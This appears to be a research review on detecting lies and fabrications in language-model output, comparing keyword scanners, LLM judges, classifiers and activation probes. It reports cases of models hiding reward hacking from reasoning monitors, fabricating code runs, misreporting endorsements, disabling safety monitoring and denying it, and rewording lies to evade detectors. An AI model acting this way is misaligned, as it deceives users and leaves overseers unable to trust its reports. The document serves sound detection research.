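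Emotional emphasis separated wolves from villagers better than any other marker, but the difference came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"). When Cui and colleagues removed it from their list, the difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.002 matches per 100 words. One wolf had used the word to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence, not an emotional outburst.

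Cui and colleagues also trained a text classifier, which distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. In a control test, the same type of classifier distinguished ordinary villagers from players with special roles on the villagers' own side, such as the seer, with 89.8% accuracy. Players with different roles have different things to talk about, so a classifier can tell them apart by topic without learning anything about deception. An audit could have the same problem if most of its deceptive examples came from, say, coding tasks and most of its honest ones from casual chat.

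Neither the Werewolf study nor RogueAI checked whether individual statements were false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) came closer in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* by sorting deceptive statements into types. They ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate a crew, with every player based on Meta's Llama 3.2. A second model, Google's Gemini, classed 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and 2.2% as outright falsehoods.

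Hedges in such a game may therefore indicate evasion more than fabrication. A hedge scanner should do well on equivocation, which is vague by definition. But one of Milkowski and Weninger's examples of a falsehood, "I was in Medbay the whole time", is short and confident and contains no hedge. The agent that said it had been in another room after a killing. These proportions come from one fairly old model, and a hedge scanner would find even less in the statements of a model that lies more boldly.

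A study of verbal cues can show that a marker correlated with deception for the speakers and task it covered, but not that the correlation will hold for a new model or a different task. The reversals between datasets and games are a reason to expect that many of these correlations will not hold. Testing whether a detector would still catch the same lie in different words requires an experiment that rewords the lie without changing its content.

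## Experiments that change the wording and keep the falsehood

In a rewording experiment, researchers start with statements they know to be false, change the style and run the same detector on both versions. If the detector catches the original and misses the reworded version, it was relying on the wording. The comparison is fair only if both versions make the same false claim, so careful researchers also check that the rewording didn't change the meaning.

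### Rewriting false stories

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) reports two such experiments on 505 autobiographical stories, 243 truthful and 262 fabricated, from a collection called Hippocorpus. Some people wrote about a real event from the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Others saw only the summary, imagined the event and wrote a story about it. The true and false stories therefore cover similar subjects, so a classifier can't easily separate them by topic, the way the Werewolf classifier may have.

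For the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the fabricated stories to seem truthful, while the truthful ones stayed as they were. In one version it followed a general instruction, and in the other it also had guidance based on research about lying. The team then tested human judges and two programs:

- 981 people rated ten stories each. Some rated truthfulness directly. Others rated only how detailed a story was, because earlier research had found that detail is a better guide than intuition.
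- A fine-tuned language model, FLAN-T5, had learned to separate true from false on 4,542 other stories in the collection.
- A word-sequence model counted single words and runs of two or three words. It had no other information, so it was purely a surface-pattern detector.

In the second experiment, a newer model, GPT-4o, rewrote each false story twice, tailoring one version to people who rate detail and the other to the word-sequence model. For the version aimed at that model, GPT-4o had information on which words the model relied on most and how the original story had scored. Another 302 people rated the results.

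| Accuracy | Original lies | General rewrite | Guided rewrite | Aimed at people | Aimed at word-sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging truthfulness | 49% | 45% | 46% | not tested | not tested |
| People rating detail | 56% | 54% | 52% | 49% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 78% | 71% | 77% | not tested | not tested |
| Word-sequence model | 64% | 64% | 65% | 63% | 51% |

The figures for people were converted from *d*, the gap between the average ratings of true and false stories measured in standard deviations, using the earlier formula for single verbal cues.

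The general rewrite lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by seven points. All of the loss was on the false stories, where its recall dropped from 0.80 to 0.65. Neither version in the first experiment hurt the word-sequence model, because those rewrites left enough of its markers in place. It relied on words such as "ago" and "recent". When GPT-4o was given this information, the word-sequence model's accuracy fell to chance, and it flagged 55% of the false stories and 54% of the true ones.

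Tailoring the rewrites affected the human judges similarly. People who rated detail were at chance on the stories rewritten for them (*d* = −0.04), but they did about as well on the stories rewritten for the word-sequence model (0.36) as on the originals (0.30). A good result on a rewording test therefore shows that a detector is robust only to the kind of rewording tested.

The first experiment is weaker evidence about people. After the general rewrite, *d* for the detail ratings only fell from 0.30 to 0.21, and the two 99% confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so chance could easily explain the change. Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless concluded that rewriting had made the ratings useless, because the difference in ratings between true and false stories was no longer statistically significant.

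The team checked in two ways whether the tailored rewrites kept the original meaning. Computed similarity, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.91 for the versions aimed at people and 0.95 for those aimed at the word-sequence model. A further 244 people rated how realistically each story followed from its summary, and the originals and both kinds of rewrite all scored between 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5. These checks are fairly coarse, since a story can fit its summary and still contain new claims. In the first experiment, for example, one guided rewrite of a story about a trip to Italy added a moonlit lake beside the family's log cabin.

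Rewriting can also leave new markers. The general rewrites averaged 206 words, compared with 275 for the original lies and 311 for the true stories. By the same formula, length alone would separate those rewrites from the true stories with about 75% accuracy. A detector retrained on the rewrites could probably have caught many of them until the style changed again.

### People and language models as rewriters

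*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection to compare human rewriters with Meta's Llama 3.3. The rewriters tried to fool a text classifier with 78% accuracy. Each worked on one story, trying to make a lie seem true or a truth seem false. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. The final analysis covered 223 human and 278 model sequences of attempts.

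| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the classifier accepted as true after rewriting | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that the classifier rejected as lies after rewriting | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Classifier's AUROC on the rewritten stories | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Llama hid lies much better than people did, yet the classifier's AUROC was higher on Llama's stories. This happened because Llama made nearly every story look more truthful, including the true ones it was trying to make look false. Most of the lies scored high enough for the classifier to label them truthful, but they still tended to score as less truthful than the true stories. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them, though an auditor would first have to know that the scores had shifted.

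When people wanted a story to seem true, they used more sensory language and less language about thinking, as reality-monitoring theory predicts, and they did the reverse when they wanted it to seem false. Llama made the same kinds of change in both cases.

The published comparison understates how much the rewriting hurt the classifier's performance. It uses a starting AUROC of 0.86, which was measured on the full test set, but the rewriters received only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. On those stories the AUROC started at 1, because the classifier scored every lie as more deceptive than every truth.

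The human results depend partly on which rewrites Pfründer and colleagues kept. Independent raters found that the human rewrites fitted the story summaries less well than the originals did, so the team dropped the 70 lowest-rated human sequences, about a quarter of those remaining. They did not need to drop any of Llama's sequences for this reason.

The most important result for audits comes from an additional test in which the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the same stories and did not mention lying. After one attempt, the classifier accepted 35.4% of the lies as true. When Llama rewrote the stories to fool the classifier, its first attempt succeeded for 53.8% of the lies, so plain paraphrasing achieved about two-thirds of the effect.

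Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a story chosen for its extreme score will usually score less extremely in any new version. But the team chose the true stories in the same way, and the classifier labelled only 0.8% of them as lies after plain paraphrasing. The shift was almost entirely towards truthful labels, which suggests that the classifier scored Llama's ordinary style as truthful.

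### How far the results apply to model transcripts

Both studies used people's stories about their own lives. The classifiers had learned how invented memories differ from real ones, but an agent's invented test result is not a memory, so the percentages don't carry over to audits. The weakness itself probably does carry over, because any detector that has learned one writer's habits can fail when those habits change.

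The plain-paraphrase result also suggests a problem for auditors who want to use a detector trained on human lies. Model transcripts are already in a language model's style. If the detector classifies that style as truthful, it will miss many fabrications even though no one has disguised them.

In other ways, the experiments were harder for detectors than an audit would be. The judges and classifiers had only the story, whereas an agent's transcript often includes tool outputs that contradict its claims, and rewording the claims does not change those outputs. The rewriters in the second study also saw the classifier's score after every attempt, feedback that a model under audit normally doesn't get unless its training provides it.

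### A detector that survived rewording

A judge that compares different parts of a transcript should be harder to fool with new wording. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) tested such a judge on coding agents. The judge looks for cases where an agent acknowledges a conflict in its written reasoning and then carries on without resolving it. In one run, the agent had to reconstruct a network of causes in which nothing was allowed to influence a variable called U. Its analysis produced two links pointing to U. The agent noted the contradiction, reversed both links without asking why they had appeared, and failed the task.

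The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 44 runs by an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It flagged 16 runs, 15 of which had failed their task. Of the 28 runs it did not flag, 13 had failed.

The rewording test used eight flagged runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworded the agent's reasoning to soften signs of conflict such as "however" and "contradicts", leaving the tool calls and outputs unchanged. The judge flagged all eight runs again. The number of flagged passages fell from 13 to 11, and the judge reported the same types of conflict in five of the eight runs.

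This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate extends down to about 63%. The same model did the rewording and the judging, and Pandya and colleagues warn that shared habits of style may have inflated the agreement. Two of the eight runs were worked examples in the judge's own instructions, although the other six also survived. The researchers reworded only flagged runs, so the test can't show whether rewording causes false alarms.

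On the original wording, the judge was barely better than a keyword scanner. A program that counted words such as "however", "but" and "wait" split the runs into a high-count group, in which 90% failed, and a low-count group, in which 39% failed. That gap of 51 percentage points is slightly larger than the judge's 47. When the scanner was set to flag 16 runs, the same number as the judge, 14 of its flagged runs had failed, compared with 15 of the judge's.

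The six runs that only the judge flagged contained a median of 4.5 of the listed words, compared with 43.5 in the six that only the scanner flagged. The scanner was partly picking out agents that wrote a lot. It would presumably have done worse on the reworded runs, which had fewer of the words it counted, but the researchers did not compare the two methods on those runs.

The judge also depends on the agent to mention the problem. The rewording softened the agent's acknowledgements but kept their technical content. In a second set of 43 runs, by an agent based on Google's Gemma 4 31B, 13 contained no written reasoning. The judge flagged none of these 13, although eight had failed. Across all 43 runs, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of unflagged runs failed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

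The study measured how well the judge predicts failure, not how well it detects fabrication. No human annotators confirmed that the flagged passages showed the intended pattern. If an agent reports 42 passing tests and never mentions the failed command in its reasoning, this judge has nothing to flag. Pandya and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent declared success without checking its work and two tests then failed.

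### When training penalises the marker

Training can change a model's wording without anyone asking for a rewrite. A model rewarded for completing tasks sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Models often discuss such shortcuts openly in their written reasoning, so that discussion is a useful marker of reward hacking.

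*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the 61% refers to how often the model used terms related to hacking, and features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the same period. A keyword scanner that searched the reasoning for those terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. Recall would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6% even for a reader who caught every mention of a shortcut.

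The figures also suggest that the model became less explicit when it did mention a shortcut. If shortcuts increased by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. About 80 of those would have been openly discussed, compared with 89 at the start. That is a fall of about 10%, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The calculation is rough, because the features Google counted may not track the number of shortcuts exactly.

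A simple model of the reward explains why the marker lost its value. Suppose the model can't solve a task honestly, a shortcut earns a reward *r*, and the grader subtracts a penalty *p* if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

- An honest failure earns 0.
- A shortcut that the model discusses earns *r* − *p*.
- A shortcut that the model doesn't mention earns *r*.

The unmentioned shortcut gets the highest reward, however large the penalty is, so training reinforces silence over honesty. A real grader may also notice some shortcuts in the solution itself, which would lower the reward for silence, but the model still gains by leaving out anything that helps the grader.

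Before the penalty, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of the shortcuts it took, so a missing mention was fairly good evidence that it had taken none. By the end, it left out more than a third, so a missing mention was much weaker evidence. Any estimate of how common shortcuts are would also be biased if it assumed the old recall.

In a comparison run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that set the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. The model also may not have been concealing anything, since a model could learn a shortcut so well that it no longer reasons about it. Either way, a detector that reads only the reasoning would miss hacking that the model doesn't mention.

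Google cited the episode to show why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy can keep the marker useful, but it can't guarantee that a model's shortcuts will appear in its reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark of how well models control their written reasoning. A model with that ability might leave out a telling phrase even if training had never penalised it.

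Developers can't protect the final answer in the same way, because training has to reward good answers, and this shapes their wording. If the judges grading those answers prefer confident ones, training will tend to remove hedges from both true and false statements, which would lower a hedge scanner's recall.

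## Audits of stored transcripts

Models vary their wording even when no researcher asks them to, so the weakness found in the rewording experiments also affects searches of stored transcripts. Auditors' word searches have missed real cases and flagged text that contained none. How badly a search fails depends largely on what the auditor already knows about the test.

### A keyword search for refusals

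Dubois and colleagues were checking Cybench, a test of hacking skill made up of 40 security challenges. In each challenge, an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The agents scored lower than expected. When the team read some of the transcripts, they found that some agents had declined to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous, and others had stopped halfway. A refusal lowers the score just as a lack of skill does, so the team wanted to know how many refusals there were.

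A search of the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals. A manual review then found clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword. The wording of refusals varied widely, especially between generations of models. A longer keyword list would have caught more of them, but a list built from one model's refusals could still miss the next model's.

The team then gave a judge written definitions of four categories:

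- no refusal, where the agent makes an earnest attempt
- partial refusal, where it objects but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never attempts the task

The judge read each transcript in full because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early runs, the judge sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the team had to change the prompt.

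On 400 labelled samples, the judge reached an F1 of 0.998 at separating refusals from other transcripts. It chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. In counts, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed cases)

The standard F1 score does not count correctly cleared transcripts. If Dubois and colleagues calculated F1 for refusals this way, a score of 0.998 on 400 samples means that the judge made exactly one mistake and that at least 200 of the samples were refusals.

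A high F1 is much easier to get on such a sample than on one where the target is rare. Suppose the one mistake was a false flag among 200 transcripts without a refusal, a false positive rate of 0.5%. In 10,000 transcripts with 100 refusals, the same judge would flag all 100 and about 50 others, giving a precision of 67% and an F1 of 0.80.

A single researcher set the labels because Dubois and colleagues considered refusal fairly objective. They name GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and credit the result to Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced the score. They describe the labelled sample as a quarter of their data, but a quarter of their 1,247 transcripts would be about 312. They give no F1 for the keyword search, so the size of the judge's advantage is unknown.

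The main limitation for audits of deception is that the judge was looking for refusals. A careful reader can find a refusal in the transcript, but a made-up test result can look exactly like a real one. Dubois and colleagues themselves note that language-model scanners detect explicit signs of reward hacking better than subtle ones.

The team's own review found cases close to fabrication, in which agents abandoned a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. The team widened its definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable. But an agent that blames a broken environment may be right. A judge can tell only if the transcript includes the relevant tool outputs or the auditor supplies the known solution.

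Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* that semantic matching recovers failures that word rules miss. This is weak evidence, because the paper lists the same results (42 failures found, 11 novel ones and an accuracy of 0.76) in one table for a version with semantic matching added and in another for a version with it removed.

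Keyword search is better suited to text from ordinary software. Dubois and colleagues published a second scanner that looks for "command not found" in tool outputs and returns the missing command, the tool and the message. Error messages have nearly fixed wording that doesn't change with the model's style, so a pattern can catch most of them.

### Claims of having run code

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searched for fabrication directly. It introduced AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 calculation problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and the environment. In the main version, a model writes a short Python program, and separate software runs the program and grades the number it returns. In another version, the model works through the problem in prose and states the result.

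The team wanted to catch models that claim to have done calculations they never did, and had found examples in the published answers from two earlier benchmarks. In one, a model described running code that apparently never ran, and the benchmark recorded this as an ordinary calculation failure. In the other, GPT-4o said it had used a Taylor expansion to find the accuracy of a numerical method, but its visible argument used a rule of thumb. A grader that sees only final answers can't distinguish such cases from arithmetic mistakes.

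For their own benchmark, Ran and colleagues scanned the models' responses for wording that suggested a false claim of this kind. Two automated annotators screened the flagged responses, and two experts in the field then confirmed ten cases in which a model had completely made up a code run. The ten cases covered eight combinations of model and problem, since two combinations produced the same fabrication in two separate runs. Eight cases came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted for climate research, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, a fairly small general model. The scan found none in the strongest models.

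Ten is a small number compared with the roughly 21,000 answers that the benchmark's 16 main configurations alone gave over three runs. But it is a minimum, because a word scan can find only the fabrications that use the words it searches for. The scan would miss a response such as "Iterating to convergence gives 2.4 micrometres", which mentions neither code nor Python but claims a calculation that may never have happened.

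The lack of cases from the strongest models calls for particular caution, because Ran and colleagues describe a subtler kind of misreporting by one of them. In one problem, the model had to use Turner's coefficients to calculate how a pollutant plume from a factory spreads on an overcast night. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, reported using Turner's coefficients but used Briggs's instead. A word search would have found nothing wrong, because the response named the required method. Only someone who knows both sets of coefficients and compares the description with the calculation would notice the mismatch.

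Ran and colleagues treat that problem as an illustration and leave it out of their statistics on the limits of the strongest models. They classify this kind of misreporting as milder than making up an execution. It may even be an honest error, if the model confused the two sets of coefficients. But an auditor who checked only whether the response named the right method would think the answer complied.

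The scan also had an advantage that most audits lack, because the model in the prose version of the test had no program to run, so any claim to have run one was false. When an auditor knows that a model can't run code, the phrase "I ran the code" is close to proof of fabrication. In transcripts from a working coding agent, the phrase is usually true, so a search for it would return mostly honest reports.

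### A matcher that did worse with more text

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, found that searching the whole transcript instead of just the final answer would have made detection much worse for one kind of deception.

The study's goal was to remove deceptive behaviour from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In most test items, the model's most important goal, according to the system prompt, was to keep the user happy by agreeing, and the user then suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. A response counted as deceptive if the model affirmed the wrong answer under this pressure but did not give it when asked the plain question.

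Tang and Khanna counted these capitulations with a program that flagged an item if any of three sampled answers asserted the user's false claim. The program ignored the model's written reasoning. They report that matching words across the whole output would have missed about 70% of the original models' capitulations. At that rate, the measured share of deceptive items for QwQ would have been roughly 20% instead of 67%.

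The misses probably came from cases where the model recalled the correct answer before agreeing with the user's wrong one. In one, QwQ's reasoning correctly stated where the airliner Concorde was assembled, then settled on affirming the user's wrong guess. The output therefore contained both answers, and word matching cannot establish which one the model finally asserted. A person or judge reading for meaning would find the same passage the best evidence of a lie in the transcript, because it suggests that the model knew the truth.

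The program still missed capitulations when it searched only the final answer. Tang and Khanna had Anthropic's Claude read 60 items from the original models that the program had not flagged, and it found capitulations in 25 of them. If that share was the same for both models, the program caught about 85% of QwQ's capitulations and 78% of the other model's.

The program also flagged items that were not deceptive. Sometimes the model gave the same wrong answer without any pressure, which Tang and Khanna counted as an honest error. But the program's precision changed most when training changed the model's style. They tried several training methods, including these two:

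- Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the model's earlier deceptive answers less likely but gives it nothing to say instead.
- PACT, their own method, trains the model on its own honest answers, with added reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it.

The last column of the table divides the share of items judged deceptive by the share flagged.

| Model | Training | Flagged by the program | Judged deceptive | Program's precision |
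|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Original | 72.0% | 66.6% | 93% |
| QwQ-32B | NPO | 20.6% | 2.5% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | PACT | 2.8% | 1.0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | Original | 65.0% | 50.4% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | NPO | 41.7% | 25.0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | PACT | 6.7% | 2.5% | 38% |

After NPO, QwQ kept its flattering manner but mostly dropped the false claim. For example, it would assure the user that their intuition was "so close" to the truth. Of 25 flagged items that Claude read, 20 were flattering without the false claim and 3 were deceptive. An auditor relying on the program would have concluded that more than a quarter of the original deception remained, but by Claude's verdicts only about 4% did.

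The program also missed correct answers. It credited the NPO-trained QwQ with a correct answer under pressure only 22.4% of the time, but when Claude read one answer to each of 40 questions, it found the correct answer in 31. Most of this model's deception disappeared while its flattering style continued, the reverse of the earlier example, in which a model began to write more plainly and lost the markers but kept fabricating.

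The share of missed cases also changed after training. Claude found 25 capitulations among 60 unflagged items from the original models, but none among 50 from models trained on their own honest answers without the added reasoning. A correction based on the original models' error rates would therefore have been wrong after training. These comparisons depend on Claude's verdicts, which Tang and Khanna did not check against human readers. When Claude reviewed 47 flags a second time, it agreed with its first verdict on 42.

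An auditor could instead search the reasoning for a stated intention to deceive. Tang and Khanna looked for such statements in an early test of the DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen. When a system prompt gave the model a role that required denying a known fact, the intention appeared in 67–81% of its deceptive reasoning. When the prompt told it to please the user, the share was about 59%. When the user suggested a wrong answer, with no instruction to agree, the share was zero, and the model reasoned its way to the user's answer without mentioning the user.

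The numbers are rough because Tang and Khanna used an earlier detector and a different judge for this test. But the pattern suggests that a search for admissions may work well on deception that researchers set up and find nothing when deception arises by itself. This is a concern for audits of ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to deceive.

### Counting changes of mind

Word searches can also find far too much. Some reasoning models appear to have "Aha!" moments, in which they drop a failing approach and find a better one. The evidence for these moments is often a phrase such as "Wait... let's re-evaluate". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such phrases mark a real change of approach. They examined more than a million samples of written reasoning about maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block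 puzzle.

The study compared three detectors. The loosest flags any reasoning that contains a phrase from a list of cues such as "wait", "actually", "instead" and "contradiction", so it can flag an ordinary proof by contradiction that involves no change of plan. The second uses the list only as a filter. If a phrase matches, GPT-4o judges whether the model then made a material revision, such as rejecting an earlier idea or switching to a different method. The strictest also requires that earlier versions of the model failed the problem and rarely changed course on it, and that changing course now improves accuracy.

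With GPT-4o's judgement added, 6.31% of all samples contained a change of approach. The strictest detector flagged 1.79%. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier work in which detection methods misclassified superficial hesitation as insight at rates of up to 30% in some settings.

One of their experiments shows the over-counting clearly. They had models answer each problem twice and began the second attempt with "Wait, we need to reconsider." A detector that only looks for cue phrases would flag every second attempt, because the researchers had inserted the phrase themselves. One small model produced 320,000 pairs of answers in the maths part of the experiment. The second attempt turned a wrong answer into a right one in 16% of the pairs and a right answer into a wrong one in 7%. In the other 77%, both answers were right or both were wrong.

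Even a real change of approach was not a reliable sign of good work. On maths, the same model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed course by itself and 32.7% of the time when it didn't, but on crosswords it was right more often when it changed course (20.1% against 9.6%). Across all tasks, it was right 2.57% of the time when it changed course and 16.44% when it didn't. This gap exaggerates the harm because about five-sixths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way.

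The combined detector is stricter than a keyword scanner, but it still misses any change of approach that the model makes without using a listed phrase. To check for these, human annotators read 100 responses without any cue words and found no qualifying changes. That is reassuring but far from conclusive, because zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the detector found changes in only 2.65% of this model's maths samples. If most responses contain no cue word, the detector could have missed as many changes as it found.

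The labels are also uncertain. When six volunteers judged 20 samples of reasoning, pairs of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 18 of the 20. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also give two conflicting ranges, 0–0.25% and 4.7–5.2%, for how often DeepSeek-R1 changed approach on the same maths problems. The exact rates are therefore less dependable than the finding that cue phrases and changes of approach are different things.

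An auditor looking for deception cannot reliably identify honest self-correction by searching transcripts for "actually" or "I was wrong". A model can write these words and then repeat the same false claim, or correct a claim without using them.

### Fabrications found in use

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported fluent fabrications by OpenAI's o3. In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop, which it once described as a 2021 MacBook Pro. It had no laptop, and in these tests it had no tool for running code. Transluce's researchers noticed such claims while talking with the model. They then had an AI agent hold many more conversations with it and used a language model to search the transcripts for false claims.

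o3's claims had few of the verbal cues that theories of human lying predict. It gave the make and year of a computer, the kind of checkable detail that liars are expected to avoid. A keyword scanner could have counted the mentions of a laptop once someone had noticed the first few, but before then an auditor would have had little reason to list "laptop" as a sign of deception.

Agents can also repeat a false claim from one message to the next. In AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together on open-ended goals, agents sent about 300 outreach emails in 2025 and presented a charity's rejection as an endorsement. The project's organisers found the falsehood when they reviewed the emails afterwards. Endorsements are normal in outreach emails, so neither a keyword scanner nor a judge reading the email without the charity's reply would have had much reason to flag the claim.

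When several agents work together, it is also harder for an auditor to tell whether a false statement is a fabrication or an honest error. If one agent writes a false endorsement in shared notes, others may repeat it in good faith and in the same confident wording. To find where the claim began, the auditor has to trace it back through the earlier messages.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two more recent incidents, which OpenAI described in October 2026. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

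If an agent denies changing the monitoring system, a record of changes to that system could prove the denial false, but calling it a lie would also require evidence that the agent knew what it had done.

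## Tests of trained classifiers and probes on known falsehoods

Evidence that a model knew its statement was false can come from its written reasoning, its behaviour elsewhere or its internal states. An activation probe reads the internal states, so it may still detect a falsehood when the final message sounds confident. But like a text classifier, a probe can learn any difference between the honest and deceptive examples in its training data, including differences in wording. Researchers check for this weakness by testing probes on known falsehoods in settings unlike the training setting.

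### Training a probe

Many recent lie probes follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

1. Take about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Feed each statement to the model twice as if it were the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
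3. Record the model's internal numbers at one layer for each word fragment of the reply, except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that uses these numbers to predict which instruction the model received.

The probe scores each word fragment in a new reply and averages the scores. The auditor then needs a threshold, for example one at which the probe flags 1% of ordinary replies.

Leaving out the last five fragments stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true, because "The blue whale is the" could still continue with "largest" or "smallest". The probe can't learn from the wording of the reply either, since the reply is the same in both halves of the training data. The halves differ only in the instruction and its effects inside the model. Those effects may include something like an intention to deceive, but also a trace of the word "deceptive" or of playing an unpleasant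 character. These always occur together in the training data, so the regression cannot separate them.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Researchers usually train probes for factual errors on real answers labelled right or wrong, which gives the probes more shortcuts to learn. They call these errors hallucinations, a term that covers both honest mistakes and fabrications.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut in RAGTruth, a popular dataset in which models use material supplied in the prompt to answer questions, write summaries or turn structured data into prose. In the test answers from Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, 82% of the data-to-prose answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 34% of the other answers.

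A rule that flags every data-to-prose answer and nothing else catches 54% of the hallucinations, with a false positive rate of 12%. Its AUROC is 0.71, without using the content of the answers. ReDeEP, the leading detector at the time, uses the model's internal workings and scored 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version. The older probe SAPLMA scored 0.70. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP on one task at a time, its AUROC was only 0.40 to 0.64.

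The data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a standard format for structured data. A simple probe on the model's internal states could identify these prompts without error. A detector trained on all three tasks can therefore score well by recognising the format, which is a surface marker even if the detector detects it in the internal states rather than the text.

Some signal remained within each task, where the team's own simple probes scored 0.64 to 0.69, but it did not carry over to new data. Five detectors developed on RAGTruth had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages.

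Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, ran a larger comparison of 22 detection methods across 12 models and six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. To measure how much the wording alone reveals, they built a control that compares the words of the two answers without access to the model. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the control had an AUROC of 0.98. A probe with a similar score may only be responding to the same differences in phrasing.

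The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.3 70B. In HaluBench and RAGTruth, the prompt does not contain the answers.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| SAPLMA, a probe on one layer | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT, a probe on changes between layers | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| HaMI, a probe on several sampled answers | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
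| HaloScope, which learns without labels | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between ten answers | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but its score fell to 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers. HaMI also did well on HaluEval but was at chance on RAGTruth. Several other published detectors, including HaloScope, were close to chance even on HaluEval.

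SAPLMA and DRIFT performed best, with an average AUROC of 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models, but the evidence for them is weaker than this score suggests. The paper's results table gives the text control 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may account for part of the two probes' success. A diagram in the paper puts the control at about 0.50, but the margin reported for DRIFT agrees with the table. The HaluBench labels also came from an automated judge, so a probe could score well by predicting the judge's mistakes.

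*PARALLAX* states in its text that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. SAPLMA did much better in the 2025 study of the same dataset. One possible reason is that the *PARALLAX* sample, described as news and question answering, left out the data-to-prose task and therefore the JSON shortcut.

The simplest internal signal is the probability a model gives to each word it writes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that these probabilities barely separated true answers from false ones. They report AUROCs of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth, although their results table gives 0.51 and 0.52. A model can give a fabrication probabilities as high as those it gives a true answer, so a detector can't rely on low probabilities to reveal uncertainty that the text doesn't show.

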